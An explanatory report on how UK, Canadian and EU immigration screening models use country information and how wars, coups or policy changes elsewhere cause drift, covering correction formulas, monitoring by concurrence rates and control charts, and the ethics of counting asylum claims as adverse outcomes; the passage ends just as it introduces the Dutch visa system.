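# How governments update screening models when conditions in other countries change

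## How government screening models use information about countries

A screening model is a set of rules or a statistical model that sorts people or applications by expected risk or complexity, whether or not it makes the final decision. Immigration departments use such models because they receive more applications than their officers can examine closely. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, counted over 2.75 million applications for UK visitor visas in the year to June 2025, and about 1,670 staff working on them. Officials therefore examine some cases briefly and others at length. Using a model's output to decide how much scrutiny a case gets is called routing, or triage.

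Many of these models rely on country context, meaning conditions in or concerning a country: conflict, government, economy, documents, migration routes and visa policy. These conditions change, sometimes within a week, but a model stays the same until someone updates it. Most of the evidence on what happens when conditions change comes from three systems: the United Kingdom's visa routing tool, Canada's visitor visa triage, and the European Union's travel authorisation system, which screens travellers who need no visa.

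### One application, from form to decision

Nadia, an invented applicant, is a pharmacist who wants to spend three weeks with her sister in Leeds. She needs a visa because of her nationality, and she has never left her own country. Her form goes through up to three rounds of automatic tests under the Home Office's guidance for UK visa staff, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023).

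The software first compares Nadia's answers with risk profiles, combinations of attributes that officials have linked to past abuse, and with telephone numbers and email addresses from earlier fraudulent applications. A match would make her case "complex" and end the sorting. Nadia matches nothing, so the software looks for a single strong indicator. Earlier visits that complied with UK immigration law would make her case "non-complex", and a declared criminal record would make it complex. She has neither, so the software checks nine weaker factors in an applicant's favour. To be classed as non-complex, she needs three, including at least one that officials can verify from objective evidence or their own records. The Home Office keeps the nine secret, but the factors in the tool's 2020 predecessor included recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, two years of steady employment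 and a stay of under a month. If Nadia meets only the last three, and all of them rest on papers she supplies herself, her case is complex even though nothing in it counts against her.

An officer then takes over. Non-complex cases normally go to an administrative officer, who may grant a visa but not refuse one, and must pass doubtful cases up. Complex cases go to an executive officer, one grade higher, who may grant or refuse a visa. Nadia's officer reads her documents, may ask for "enrichment" (extra checks, such as a call to her bank or an interview), and decides under the Immigration Rules. The guidance forbids officers from using the route as a reason for the decision.

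In Canada, a model makes part of the visa decision. *Uses of technology across the department*, an inventory published by the federal immigration department (IRCC), describes a tool that approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications from overseas. An officer then assesses admissibility, which covers security and criminality, and makes the final decision. When IRCC (2022) extended the system to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada, it stressed that only an officer can refuse an application.

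### Why the route matters when a person decides

Tuckett concluded that the way the Home Office's tool routes an application affects the level of scrutiny the application receives. The Home Office maintains that the tool decides nothing, which is true only of the final outcome. The daily targets for visitor visa staff support Tuckett's conclusion. Managers expected 22 to 35 decisions a day on complex cases and 35 to 80 on non-complex ones, depending on the group of countries. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that leaves roughly 13 to 20 minutes for a complex case and 6 to 13 for a non-complex one.

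How a case is classified also affects how long the applicant waits. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, examined about 6,300 applications that the UK received on one day in November 2022, all from applicants who had paid the same standard fee. Staff finished 92% of the non-complex cases within the published standard of 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones and 30% of the cases that an administrative officer had passed up to a senior colleague. A shortage of trained executive officers explains some of the gap.

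There is good evidence that routing changes how much time and attention an application gets, but little evidence that it affects the decision. Neal sampled 100 files and found no sign in 81 that the route had influenced the decision. In the other 19, officers had noted that they took the route into account, which staff explained as standard wording. A complex route also doesn't always lead to extra checks. Among sponsored student applications that the UK tool marked complex in 2024 and early 2025, Tuckett found that 43% had no additional check or interview, and that officers granted 69%.

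### Four places where country context enters

The simplest way to use information about countries is to list nationalities. In the UK, a minister's authorisation permits closer examination of people from listed countries, which equality law would otherwise treat as direct discrimination. Neal reports that a country's place on the list depends on statistics about asylum claims by its nationals, or about how often officers refuse them on grounds such as false statements and forged documents. Lists can also favour people. He found that people of four nationalities that officials considered low-risk went straight to the non-complex route, but he found no rule that sent people to the complex route on nationality alone.

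Applications that take the complex route usually do so because they match a **risk profile**, which combines nationality with other attributes. The equivalent in the EU's travel authorisation law is a specific risk indicator. One example in the Home Office guidance is first-time travellers of a listed nationality who live in their own country and work for a particular employer, where applications from this group have turned out to contain forged bank statements. If Nadia's hospital were that employer, she would match the profile in the first round and her good points would never count. Neal counted 41 profiles that led to the complex route at the end of 2022. By mid-2025, visitor visas had over 200, a senior manager told inspectors.

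Screening models can also pick up differences between countries through **weights learned from past decisions**, even if nobody writes a country's name into the rules. A weight is how strongly an input raises or lowers the prediction. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the usual method, supervised learning, in which developers give a program a training set of past cases, each with its inputs (x) and known output (y), and the program works out a function, y = f(x), that it can apply to new cases. Suppose officers once approved 95 of every 100 repeat visitors from one country and 60 of every 100 from another. A program with access to nationality, or to something that tracks it such as place of birth, will tend to favour the first group. Canada's version turns the patterns it finds into if-then rules, which the department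 does not disclose. By 2020, Nalbandian reports, Canada was running one system for online applications from China and two for applications from India, which allows different rules for different countries even if no rule mentions nationality.

The least visible of the four is **the choice of adverse outcome**, the later event that a model is built to predict or prevent. Tuckett found that the UK's visitor visa profiles are based on asylum claims by people who had been given visas and on refusals for deception, rather than on overstaying, because the Home Office does not trust its own departure records enough to use them. A senior manager added that asylum claims were a key focus because they were measurable and expensive. This choice affects which changes in a country the model picks up. A war can sharply increase asylum claims from a country while its tourists and business visitors still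 go home on time, and a model built on claims will reflect only the increase. Canada's learned rules predict what officers do rather than what visitors do. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file.

### Hand-written rules and learned models

People write some screening rules by hand, based on what they believe about the world, while programs learn other rules from past cases. The UK tool uses hand-written rules. In *Visas*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Malhotra (2024) stated that neither the tool nor its predecessor used AI. Canada's visitor visa tools combine officers' rules with learned ones, while its electronic travel authorisation and its temporary emergency programme for Ukrainians use only officers' rules.

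Canada's learned model does not keep up with events by itself. IRCC says that the department controls every change to the rules and that the system creates none of its own. Both kinds of model therefore stay the same between updates. The profile about forged bank statements describes what one employer's staff were doing when an intelligence officer looked, and if the forgers move to another employer, the profile will keep flagging pharmacists. A rule is stale if it remains in force after its evidence no longer describes present conditions. A learned model has the same problem, but it is harder to spot. Its patterns describe past applicants and how officers treated them. Applicants or officers' treatment of them can change while the software runs as designed, and a change that makes the outputs less accurate is called drift.

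The UK's seasonal worker visa shows how a war might make past compliance data misleading, although the Home Office does not run these applications through its routing tool. A manager told Tuckett's inspectors that the visa's main users were at first Ukrainians, who largely complied with the rules, and that compliance fell after the war began and other nationalities replaced them. If so, the high compliance of the early years mostly reflected how Ukrainians behaved and was a poor guide to how later workers would. The Home Office calls the manager's statement conjecture and blames certain recruitment providers for the non-compliance. Officials typically disagree in this way about whether a change in the figures is due to the country, the people or the intermediaries.

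### Two kinds of error and who bears them

A screening model can subject someone to needless scrutiny, which may lead to a needless refusal, or it can let through a case that officers would have wanted to stop. Needless scrutiny makes applicants wait longer and produce more documents, and they sometimes miss weddings or funerals as a result. One profile that Neal examined covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain application centre. Its justification was that around 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. Around 94% had not, but the profile sent all matching applicants to the slower route. It didn't require any specific check, so Neal had difficulty seeing how it would address the risk. The Home Office replied that a more senior officer's attention was itself a form of scrutiny. A profile can be useful even if it is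 wrong about most of the people it flags, but assessing this one requires comparing the 6% with the rate among other applicants.

Missed risks mainly burden the state, which must house asylum claimants or find and remove overstayers. Tuckett calls removal difficult, time-consuming and costly. Later applicants are also affected, because asylum claims by one year's visitors help to put their country on the next list. The department uses "missed risk" as an administrative label, not a moral judgement. Claiming asylum is lawful, and a visa counted as an error may have allowed someone to escape a country that had collapsed into fighting.

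Wrongly granted visas are easier to detect than wrongly refused ones. A visitor who claims asylum appears in the department's records, and UK visa staff receive daily updates on such cases. A genuine visitor whom an officer refused stays at home, so there is no evidence that she would have left on time. Tuckett's inspectors sampled 100 files of visa holders who later received removal notices for overstaying, and 69 had gone through without any enrichment. Because the sample contains only people who overstayed, it cannot show how many unchecked visitors went home. It also cannot show how many of the 69 a check would have caught.

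### Override, update, suspension and retirement

When officials think a model is wrong about a country they can do four different things, which public statements often blur.

An **override** is a person's decision to depart from the model's output in one case. A UK administrative officer who distrusts a non-complex file can re-route it as complex. In Canada, an officer reviewing a visitor's request to stay longer can overturn the tool's finding of eligibility. Overrides don't change the model, so a faulty country rule keeps producing the same output however often officers correct it. Neal found that staff at one UK centre had noticed non-complex cases from certain overseas application centres kept coming back as complex, so they ignored the tool and gave all such cases to executive officers. This was in effect a new country rule, but it was informal and applied only at that centre.

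An **update** changes the rule or model for everyone assessed afterwards. In one simple update, the Home Office changed how far back the UK tool looked when giving credit for compliant travel, from five years to seven, because hardly anyone had been able to travel for two years during the pandemic. Neal learned of the change from case notes, because the published policy still listed five years. The rule owner is responsible for updates, and is the named person or unit that must keep a rule accurate and lawful while it is in use.

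**Suspension** takes a rule or model out of use for a time, and **retirement** withdraws it for good. In both cases applications keep arriving, so officials need another way to sort them from the first day. A suspended model may return, and if nobody updates it during the pause, it will have the same country data as when it stopped. A change announced as a suspension can also turn out to be permanent. In August 2020, facing a legal challenge over race discrimination, the Home Office told staff that it was suspending the Streaming Tool, which had rated visa applicants red, amber or green partly by nationality. The tool never returned, and Malhotra's answer four years later described it as discontinued.

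## How events abroad make a screening model wrong

A war, a coup or a new visa policy can cause different kinds of drift in a screening model, and each kind needs a different fix. Statisticians have a notation that helps distinguish them.

As in supervised learning, x is everything the model uses about an applicant, and y here records whether the adverse outcome later happened. P(x) is the mix of applicants. P(y) is the base rate, the share of all applicants who have the adverse outcome. P(y|x) is that share among applicants with particular features, which a risk score tries to estimate. P(x|y) is the share of people with the adverse outcome who had those features. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution of x and y in the training data and in the cases a model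 meets later. They wanted to standardize the field's terms because they had found six other names for the same idea.

### Three kinds of drift

The mildest kind is a change in who applies, called covariate shift, in which P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose Nadia's government makes passports cheaper, and thousands of people who have never been abroad apply to visit relatives. If first-time travellers with a given job and income go home as reliably as they always did, a score that was correct for such a person remains correct. But the UK tool gives credit for earlier compliant visits, which these applicants cannot have, so more of the caseload will take the complex route. A learned model's training data may also include only a few dozen first-time travellers, so a poor estimate that once affected few people now affects thousands.

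In label shift, the share of people with each outcome, P(y), changes, but the features of people with a given outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of pneumonia in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before, so a patient with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia. The migration equivalent would be repression that reaches all parts of a society evenly. Three times as many visitors would claim asylum, but they would have the same spread of ages, jobs and savings as earlier claimants. Every applicant's risk would then rise by an amount officials could calculate.

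The third kind, concept shift, is a change in how features relate to the outcome. P(y|x) changes even if the mix of applicants does not, and it changes differently for different features. Suppose Nadia's currency loses three quarters of its value. She still works at the hospital, and her bank statement still shows two years of regular pay. Both used to be evidence that she had something to go back to. Now a month's salary buys in Leeds what a week's used to, and a steady job may no longer separate the people who will return from the people who won't. A model that still weights her job as heavily as before will understate her risk. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a collapse also prices many people out of travelling, and those who can still afford the fare may have more to return to.

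Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe concept shift as the hardest of these to handle. When the mix of applicants and the meaning of their features change together, they call the problem "impossible to solve", though they add that such combinations are rarer. In migration they are probably not rare, since the currency collapse alone reduces the number of people who can show enough savings, increases the number who want to leave, and makes a steady job weaker evidence.

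They also argue that the direction of cause and effect determines which kinds of drift can affect a model. An illness causes its symptoms, so doctors can reasonably assume that the symptoms stay the same when the illness spreads. With credit card fraud, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Visa data contain both patterns. A plan to stay abroad can affect what appears on the form, such as borrowed money in a bank account, while a good job can cause someone to go home. Officials therefore can't assume label shift just because the base rate has changed.

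### Correcting a score when the base rate changes

If the change really is label shift, the correction takes one line of arithmetic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. They multiply the model's probability for each outcome by the ratio of that outcome's new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. With only two outcomes, this amounts to multiplying the odds:

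new odds = old odds × [new base rate ÷ (1 − new base rate)] ÷ [old base rate ÷ (1 − old base rate)]

Take a country whose adverse rate rises from 2% to 6%, and an applicant whom the model scores at 10%.

- The applicant's old odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.111.
- The multiplier is (0.06 ÷ 0.94) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98), or about 3.13.
- The new odds are 0.111 × 3.13, or about 0.348.
- The corrected score is 0.348 ÷ 1.348, or about 26%.

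The base rate tripled, but an applicant's score rises by a smaller factor because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An applicant at 1% moves to about 3%, and one at 50% moves to about 76%.

The consequences depend on how the department uses the scores. Suppose it sends everyone who scores 10% or above to closer scrutiny. After the change, an applicant whom the uncorrected model scores at 3.4% has a true risk of 10%, so many applicants who should get closer scrutiny don't. If the department instead examines the riskiest fifth of applicants from each country, the correction makes no difference, because it raises every score within the country without changing their order. It does matter if the department ranks applicants from several countries together to decide whom its officers examine.

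The formula also needs a probability as input. The UK tool's hand-written rules don't produce one, so officials would have to re-examine the evidence behind each profile.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives the wrong answer if the new cases differ in kind from the old ones. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 6,000 of them with steady jobs. In an ordinary year 200 applicants claim asylum, including 40 with steady jobs. War then triples the number of claims to 600. The formula assumes that a fifth of the claimants still have steady jobs, and it puts the risk of a claim at 2.1% for people with steady jobs and 11.5% for people without. But war also drives out people with steady jobs, such as pharmacists and engineers. If half of the claimants now had steady jobs, the true figures would be about 5.0% and 7.5%. The formula would understate the risk for people with steady jobs by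 more than half and overstate it for the others.

Correcting the scores also requires the new base rate, which is hard to know promptly because asylum claims may arrive months after the visa is issued. Saerens and colleagues estimate the rate from the new applications alone, by alternately correcting the scores and averaging them until the estimate stops changing. They tested the method on artificial data, with a model trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%, and an older technique estimated 18.1%. The correction still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achievable with the true rate. The test sets were designed to satisfy the label-shift assumption.

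Lipton and colleagues extend the older technique and show that it can work with a biased or inaccurate model, provided the model's outputs distinguish between the outcomes and the label-shift assumption holds. The second condition is difficult for a visa department because the method infers a change in the base rate from a change in the model's outputs. If passports became cheaper, more first-time travellers would apply. This would also change the outputs, and officials who assumed label shift would read the change as a rise in risk. Lipton and colleagues say the task is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

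Real data rarely show which assumption is right. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) audited a model of loan repayment on LendingClub data from 2013 to 2016. The model continued to rank borrowers well, but its probabilities no longer matched the rate of bad loans. Adding one constant to the log-odds of every score, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, removed most of the mismatch. However, they could not identify the cause from the data or rule out subtler drift. A visa department in that position could not know whether a correction that worked on last year's cases would work on next year's.

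### Changes that begin outside the country of origin

A country's risk figures can change even when nothing has happened there, for example because another country has introduced a new visa rule. Suppose 1,000 of Nadia's compatriots normally apply to visit the UK, and 20 of them claim asylum after arriving. Another popular destination then imposes a strict visa requirement on them, and 500 people who would have gone there apply to the UK instead. If 70 of these also claim asylum, the rate rises from 2% to 6%, as in the earlier example, but an analyst who studied only the news from Nadia's country would not find the cause.

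The effect of diversion on the model depends on whether the form reveals who the newcomers are. If most of them have no relatives in the UK and the model knows how such people behave, only the mix of applicants, P(x), has changed, and the scores are still accurate. If they look the same on paper as the usual applicants, the same features now indicate a higher risk. Multiplying everyone's odds by 3.13 would then match the new average, but it would raise the risk score of Nadia, who was always going to visit her sister, because of a decision that a third government made about other people. The scores would also be wrong again as soon as that government reversed its decision.

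The other cause is a change in how the department that runs the model records outcomes, since an outcome enters the data only when an official records it. David Bolt, who led the overstayers inspection that his successor Tuckett later presented, found that Home Office staff were unsure whether to use both headings when recording someone who had overstayed and was then caught working illegally. Some were also unsure whether someone who claimed asylum after a visa expired still counted as an overstayer. If the Home Office told staff how to record these late claims, recorded overstaying would change most for nationalities with many of them, even if every visitor behaved as before.

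Changes to legal thresholds have the same effect. Until April 2017, people who overstayed in the UK and left voluntarily at their own expense faced a one-year re-entry ban if they had overstayed by more than 90 days. Since then the limit has been 30 days. If a model treated a ban as the adverse outcome, its data would show more adverse outcomes after the change even if visitors behaved as before, because leaving 60 days late now leads to a ban. Enforcement also affects the data. Overstayers typically come to the Home Office's attention through police work, immigration raids or their own later applications, so a campaign against one industry would raise the recorded overstay rate for the nationalities that work in it.

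### Drift measured in migration systems

The best measurement of drift in a government migration model comes from refugee placement within Switzerland, a different task from screening that uses similar data. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called GeoMatch with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration. For each of the 26 cantons, the tool predicted how much of the next three years a refugee placed there would spend in work, using features such as age, nationality, native language and family size. Between January 2020 and June 2023, a random half of about 2,000 cases received a recommendation that aimed to maximise employment. The other half received a recommendation for a random canton under the same quotas, and the officers did not know which kind they were seeing.

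Over the whole trial, the tool raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%. Almost all of the gain came from people placed in 2022 and 2023, for whom the effect was 3.9 points. For those placed in 2020 and 2021, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They also compared the tool's ranking of cantons with people's later employment. Within the upper half of the ranking, a higher place hardly predicted better employment during the pandemic, but it did later. They attribute this to the gap between the pre-pandemic training data and the pandemic labour market.

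The explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it. The researchers had not planned the comparison between periods in advance, and the difference is statistically significant with their usual adjustments (p = 0.039) but not without them (p = 0.070). The trial also provides no direct evidence about wars or coups in the countries refugees had left, because the event affected the host country's economy.

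The trial shows that routine retraining does little to protect a model against a sudden shock. The team retrained the tool roughly every quarter with the latest records, but nobody placed in early 2021 could have a complete three-year work history until 2024, when the labour market had largely recovered. Whether a change will last therefore matters as much as its size. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk models whose results arrive late, lists recurrence and speed alongside severity among the dimensions of drift.

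Newer but less complete data can reduce the error. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, found strong evidence of drift in employment records for asylum seekers in the Netherlands. They wanted to predict two years of employment for people who arrived in the summer of 2018, but the newest complete two-year records came from people who had arrived before June 2016. They used the older group to learn how first-year work relates to two-year work, and a group one year more recent to learn how personal features relate to first-year work. Combining the two groups cut the mean squared error by 20 to 25% compared with using either alone. A visa department could try the same method with early and later asylum claims.

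The method assumes that one period's change does not predict the next, but a civil war may get worse month after month. It can also make predictions less accurate if the latest period was an exception, because the older data then describe the future better. For example, a department that retrains on the months after a failed coup may produce scores that reflect a temporary panic.

A model that predicts officials' decisions can also drift when the pool of applicants changes. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) shows that where places are limited, an applicant's chances depend on who else applies. A change in the mix of applicants, P(x), then changes a given applicant's chance of acceptance, P(y|x), even if that applicant and the selection rule stay the same. This applies most directly to migration schemes with a fixed quota, but it could also affect visitor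 visas if busy officers judge files against one another.

### Whether an asylum claim should count as an adverse outcome

So far, "accurate" has meant that a model predicts y correctly, whatever y is. In the UK's visitor visa profiles, y includes asylum claims by people who were given a visa. If war triples the claims from a country, the correction above will send many more of its people to closer scrutiny, including people with good reason to flee. The update makes the predictions more accurate, but whether it is good policy depends on whether the government should include these claims in y at all.

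The case for counting them begins with the purpose of the visa. The immigration-law website Free Movement explains that every visitor to the UK must satisfy a "genuine visitor" requirement, which includes leaving at the end of the visit. *Immigration Rules Appendix V* allows visits for purposes including medical treatment, study and marriage, but not for seeking protection. Someone who obtains a visitor visa to claim asylum has therefore obtained it for a purpose the rules exclude.

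Some visitors decide to claim asylum only after they arrive. A visitor may land with a return ticket, intend to use it, and learn in the second week that the army has seized power at home. No screening could have detected an intention the visitor did not yet have. Sudden events abroad produce claims like this, and a dataset that records only "claimed asylum" does not distinguish these visitors from people who misled an officer.

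Supporters also point to the cost of housing claimants. Part of this cost comes from protecting people who turn out to be refugees, and the government accepted that part when it signed the Refugee Convention. Supporters need a separate argument for treating it as a loss to avoid.

Their remaining argument is that closer checks on a few visitors could keep the route open for the rest, because ministers may tighten the rules for everyone if many visitors claim asylum. There is some evidence that governments react this way. Bolt, whose views appear in the foreword to Tuckett's report, pointed out that the UK's 2025 white paper on immigration highlighted asylum claims by people who had come on student visas. But the argument works only if the checks find the people who are likely to claim asylum. A broad country profile mostly flags genuine visitors, and it flags more of them after a war.

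Opponents of screening for future asylum claims start from the Refugee Convention, which forbids states to return refugees to places where they face persecution. That duty does not give anyone a right to a visa. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled on the case of British officers at Prague airport who were stopping likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma, from flying to the UK. The judges found no breach of the Convention, because the travellers had not left their own country. However, they found unlawful racial discrimination, because the officers questioned Roma more intensively than other passengers. The ruling leaves a government free to screen for future asylum claims but limits how it may choose whom to screen.

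A person must normally be in the UK to claim asylum there, and the UK issues no visa for that purpose, so a visitor visa may be the only safe way in. Governments can open special routes for people fleeing a conflict, as Canada did for Ukrainians, but they decide on these one conflict at a time, and people from most conflicts get none.

Opponents argue that asylum claims rise with danger, so a model trained on claims gives its highest scores to the people in greatest need. This is only partly true, because some claims fail and many of the people in most danger cannot afford the fare or reach a visa centre. But the link is probably strong for a country that has just collapsed into war, and the correction formula responds only to the rise in claims.

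Finally, they say that closer scrutiny harms these applicants. The Home Office can reply that scrutiny does not mean refusal, and that officers grant visas in many complex cases. Nadia may still get a visa if she really is visiting her sister. But if an applicant is planning to flee, an officer who discovers the plan must refuse the visa under the genuine visitor requirement, so more effective scrutiny leads to more refusals in that group.

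The visa's purpose is therefore a good reason for an officer to refuse a particular applicant, but a weaker reason for a department to judge its model by the number of asylum claims. The visitor rules govern whom officers admit, and the department can still choose a different outcome y for its model to predict, such as failed claims only. Suppose that before the war 2% of visitors claimed asylum and officials rejected half of the claims, so 1% of visitors had a failed claim. After the war 6% claim asylum, which triples the country's risk if every claim counts. But officials now reject only a tenth of claims, so the risk falls to 0.6% if only failed claims count.

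Failed asylum claims are hard to use as a measure because decisions take time and governments sometimes stop making them, as the UK and several other European countries did for Syrians when the Assad government fell in December 2024. A department could instead count only proven deception, such as forged documents. This would exclude visitors who stayed because of a coup at home, but it would also miss people who always meant to stay and told the truth on every form.

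## What monitoring can detect and what it misses

Someone has to notice when a model stops predicting the adverse outcome its department chose. Canada's routine for checking this in visitor visa triage is one of the better described, because Nalbandian reconstructed it from government documents and interviews with civil servants.

### Canada's three tiers and its blind check

The system sorts applications using two sets of rules. Experienced visa officers wrote the first set, which sends an application straight to an officer if the applicant seems more likely to be ineligible or inadmissible, for instance because of a criminal record, or if the case needs an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. A machine-learning program produced the second set, which sorts the remaining applications into three tiers. Tier 1 contains the simplest, such as those from returning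 visitors with a good travel record, and the system approves their eligibility automatically. Officers assess eligibility in Tier 2 (medium complexity) and Tier 3 (high complexity).

The department built hundreds of models and chose one whose rules people could read, because its developers found that an opaque model performed only slightly better. Readable rules help with monitoring because an analyst can look up which rule approved a doubtful case. The officers who decide cases have less information. Bellissimo Law Group, a Canadian law firm, told Parliament that neither these officers nor the public have access to the officer-written rules.

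Each day the department gives 10% of the Tier 1 cases to officers, who assess them in full without knowing that the model has already approved their eligibility. The concurrence rate is the share of these cases in which the officer agrees with the model. The department's target was 99%, and Nalbandian reports that the system met it from its launch in 2018 until 19 February 2020.

For the other 90% of Tier 1 cases, officers have instructions not to reopen eligibility unless they find something relevant while assessing admissibility or verifying the passport. The blind check is therefore the only systematic search for wrong approvals. Nalbandian worries that officers will accept the model's approvals without thinking, especially if they hear how high the concurrence rate is.

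The department also counts the applications placed in each tier every day, mainly to catch computer faults. It follows trends to judge whether to update the rules or retrain the model, and it tracks adverse behaviour by people it has admitted. These last two checks are the most likely to detect a change abroad, but they are the ones Nalbandian could learn least about. In 2021 she found no public information on which trends the department followed, how often it retrained the model, or how it recorded visitors' conduct and used those records. She dates the training data to 2015–2017 in one place and 2015–2016 in another. Even if the data ran to 2017, the newest case was about three and a half years old when her paper appeared, and the pandemic had begun in the meantime.

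In its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, IRCC has since disclosed that it updated the models for China and India in January 2022 and introduced a third model for all other countries. The briefing mentions no later update to any of them. On its website, IRCC says it routinely reviews its tools and checks that their results are consistent with full human review. In IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), written for a parliamentary committee, officials said that "a certain percentage" of the model's approvals go to an officer for full review. IRCC does not give that percentage, a current concurrence rate or a retraining schedule in any of these statements.

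Outside reviewers have not filled the gap. The peer review published with IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for the visitor visa triage dates from 2018, at least three years before the third model. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, which covers a different IRCC model, asked the department to describe its checks after launch more clearly and to say which team carries them out. Nobody outside the department can confirm that it retrains its visitor visa models on a sensible schedule, though it may well do so.

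### Why agreement is different from accuracy

The concurrence rate measures how often the model and the officers agree, and both can be out of date. Suppose officers would approve 990 of every 1,000 Tier 1 applicants from some country, and 10 of the 1,000 later overstay. After a coup, 60 overstay. If the officers haven't changed how they judge these files, they would still approve 990, and concurrence stays at 99% while the adverse rate rises sixfold.

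A fall in concurrence is more useful, but it doesn't show whether the officers or the model are wrong. Officers who follow the news may have become stricter for good reason, and the model needs updating, or they may be overreacting to a frightening week, and the model is more reliable than they are. Someone has to read the disputed files to find out.

The 99% figure also needs a baseline. If officers would approve 95% of all the applications that reach the learned rules, a model that picked Tier 1 cases at random would score 95%. The real model would then have cut disagreement from five cases in 100 to one, which is good but less striking than 99% seems on its own.

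Because the blind check covers only Tier 1, it can detect approvals that were too generous but not routing that was too strict. Suppose the learned rules become too strict with first-time travellers from one country. Those travellers would go to Tier 2 and wait longer, and the daily check would never include them. Concurrence might rise, because only the safest applicants would be left in Tier 1. The department could still detect the problem, since officers decide every Tier 2 case. If they approve nearly all the Tier 2 applicants from one country, the model is probably too strict with that country.

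### How a pooled rate hides one country

Since January 2022, one Canadian model has covered every country except China and India. When a model covers so many countries, a serious failure in one of them can barely change the overall concurrence rate. For example, if a country supplies 2% of the checked cases and disagreement there jumps from 1% to 20% while staying at 1% everywhere else, the overall disagreement rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38%. Concurrence falls only from 99.0% to about 98.6%.

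Chance could explain a fall of that size. If officers check 2,000 cases a month, they would normally disagree with the model in about 20 of them, and in about 28 after the change. Chance alone would produce 28 or more disagreements in about one month in 20. But 40 of the 2,000 cases come from the affected country, where the expected number of disagreements rises from 0.4 to 8. Anyone who looked at that country separately would see the problem in the first month.

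Statisticians do this with a control chart, which plots a figure over time against a limit that it should rarely cross. For this country, an analyst would:

1. Take a period when the model worked well and calculate the normal disagreement rate, here 1%.
2. Work out how many disagreements would be surprising at that rate. In 40 checks, three or more would occur in fewer than one month in 100.
3. Count the disagreements each month, and read the files whenever the count reaches the limit.

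A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. With 50 countries of this size, a limit of three would produce four or five false alarms a year. A limit of four would produce about one every two and a half years and still catch the jump to 20% in its first month 97% of the time.

Charts work badly for countries with few applicants. A country that accounts for one case in 1,000 would supply only two checks a month, so even a large change could take many months to show. The department could check every Tier 1 case from such a country instead of a tenth of them, which would raise the number to 20. It could also group such countries, but a group average can hide a change in one country, just as the overall rate does.

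### What visitors' conduct can and cannot reveal

Tracking what visitors do after they arrive provides evidence that doesn't depend on officers' judgement. But it covers only the people officers admitted, a gap that statisticians call the selective labels problem.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from a country after a coup. Officers refuse 400 and admit 600, of whom 12 claim asylum, a rate of 2%. If officers had admitted all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the 400 had claimed asylum, to 41.2%, if all of them had. The department's records can't narrow that range, so they don't show whether the officers picked out the risky applicants or refused 400 people who would have gone home.

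Records of overstays and asylum claims also arrive late. A visitor might receive a visa in January, travel in May and have permission to stay until November, so an overstay cannot happen until ten months after the decision. Unreliable departure records, a particular problem in the UK, add to the delay. Recent visas can also look safer than they are. If 1% of visitors claim asylum within three months of getting a visa and another 2% claim later in the year, this spring's visas will show a lower rate in early summer than last year's because less time has passed. Governments can correct for this by comparing visas over the same period after issue, for example by counting only claims made within 90 days.

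A department can get earlier warning from figures that don't depend on its own visa decisions, such as the number of people of each nationality who claim asylum in neighbouring countries. If one nationality normally makes about 20 claims a month, varying only by chance, a control chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm at 34. That would catch a sudden exodus at once, but it would be slow to catch a modest, lasting rise, because if claims settled at 26 a month, the count would reach 34 only about one month in 13.

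A cumulative chart is better for detecting slow changes. Each month the analyst adds the number of claims above 23 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 23, without letting the total drop below zero. The analyst raises an alarm when the total reaches 18. If claims settle at 26, the total grows by about three a month, and the alarm comes after six or seven months on average instead of a year or more. Real asylum claims vary more than those in this example because families travel together and people respond to the same news, so an analyst should set the limits from the country's past claims.

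An alarm of this kind is only a reason to check the visa model. Most people who flee to a neighbouring country never apply for a visa to Canada, and a rise in their numbers doesn't show which type of drift, if any, has affected those who do. But the alarm can come months before the department's own outcome data.

### The Dutch visa system and its feedback loops

Monitoring becomes harder when a model influences the data that officials later use to judge it. This could happen with the Dutch system that screens applications for short-stay visas to the Schengen area, the group of European countries that have abolished checks at their shared borders. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains how the system works in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (2023). The title, which is also the system's name, means "information-supported decision-making."

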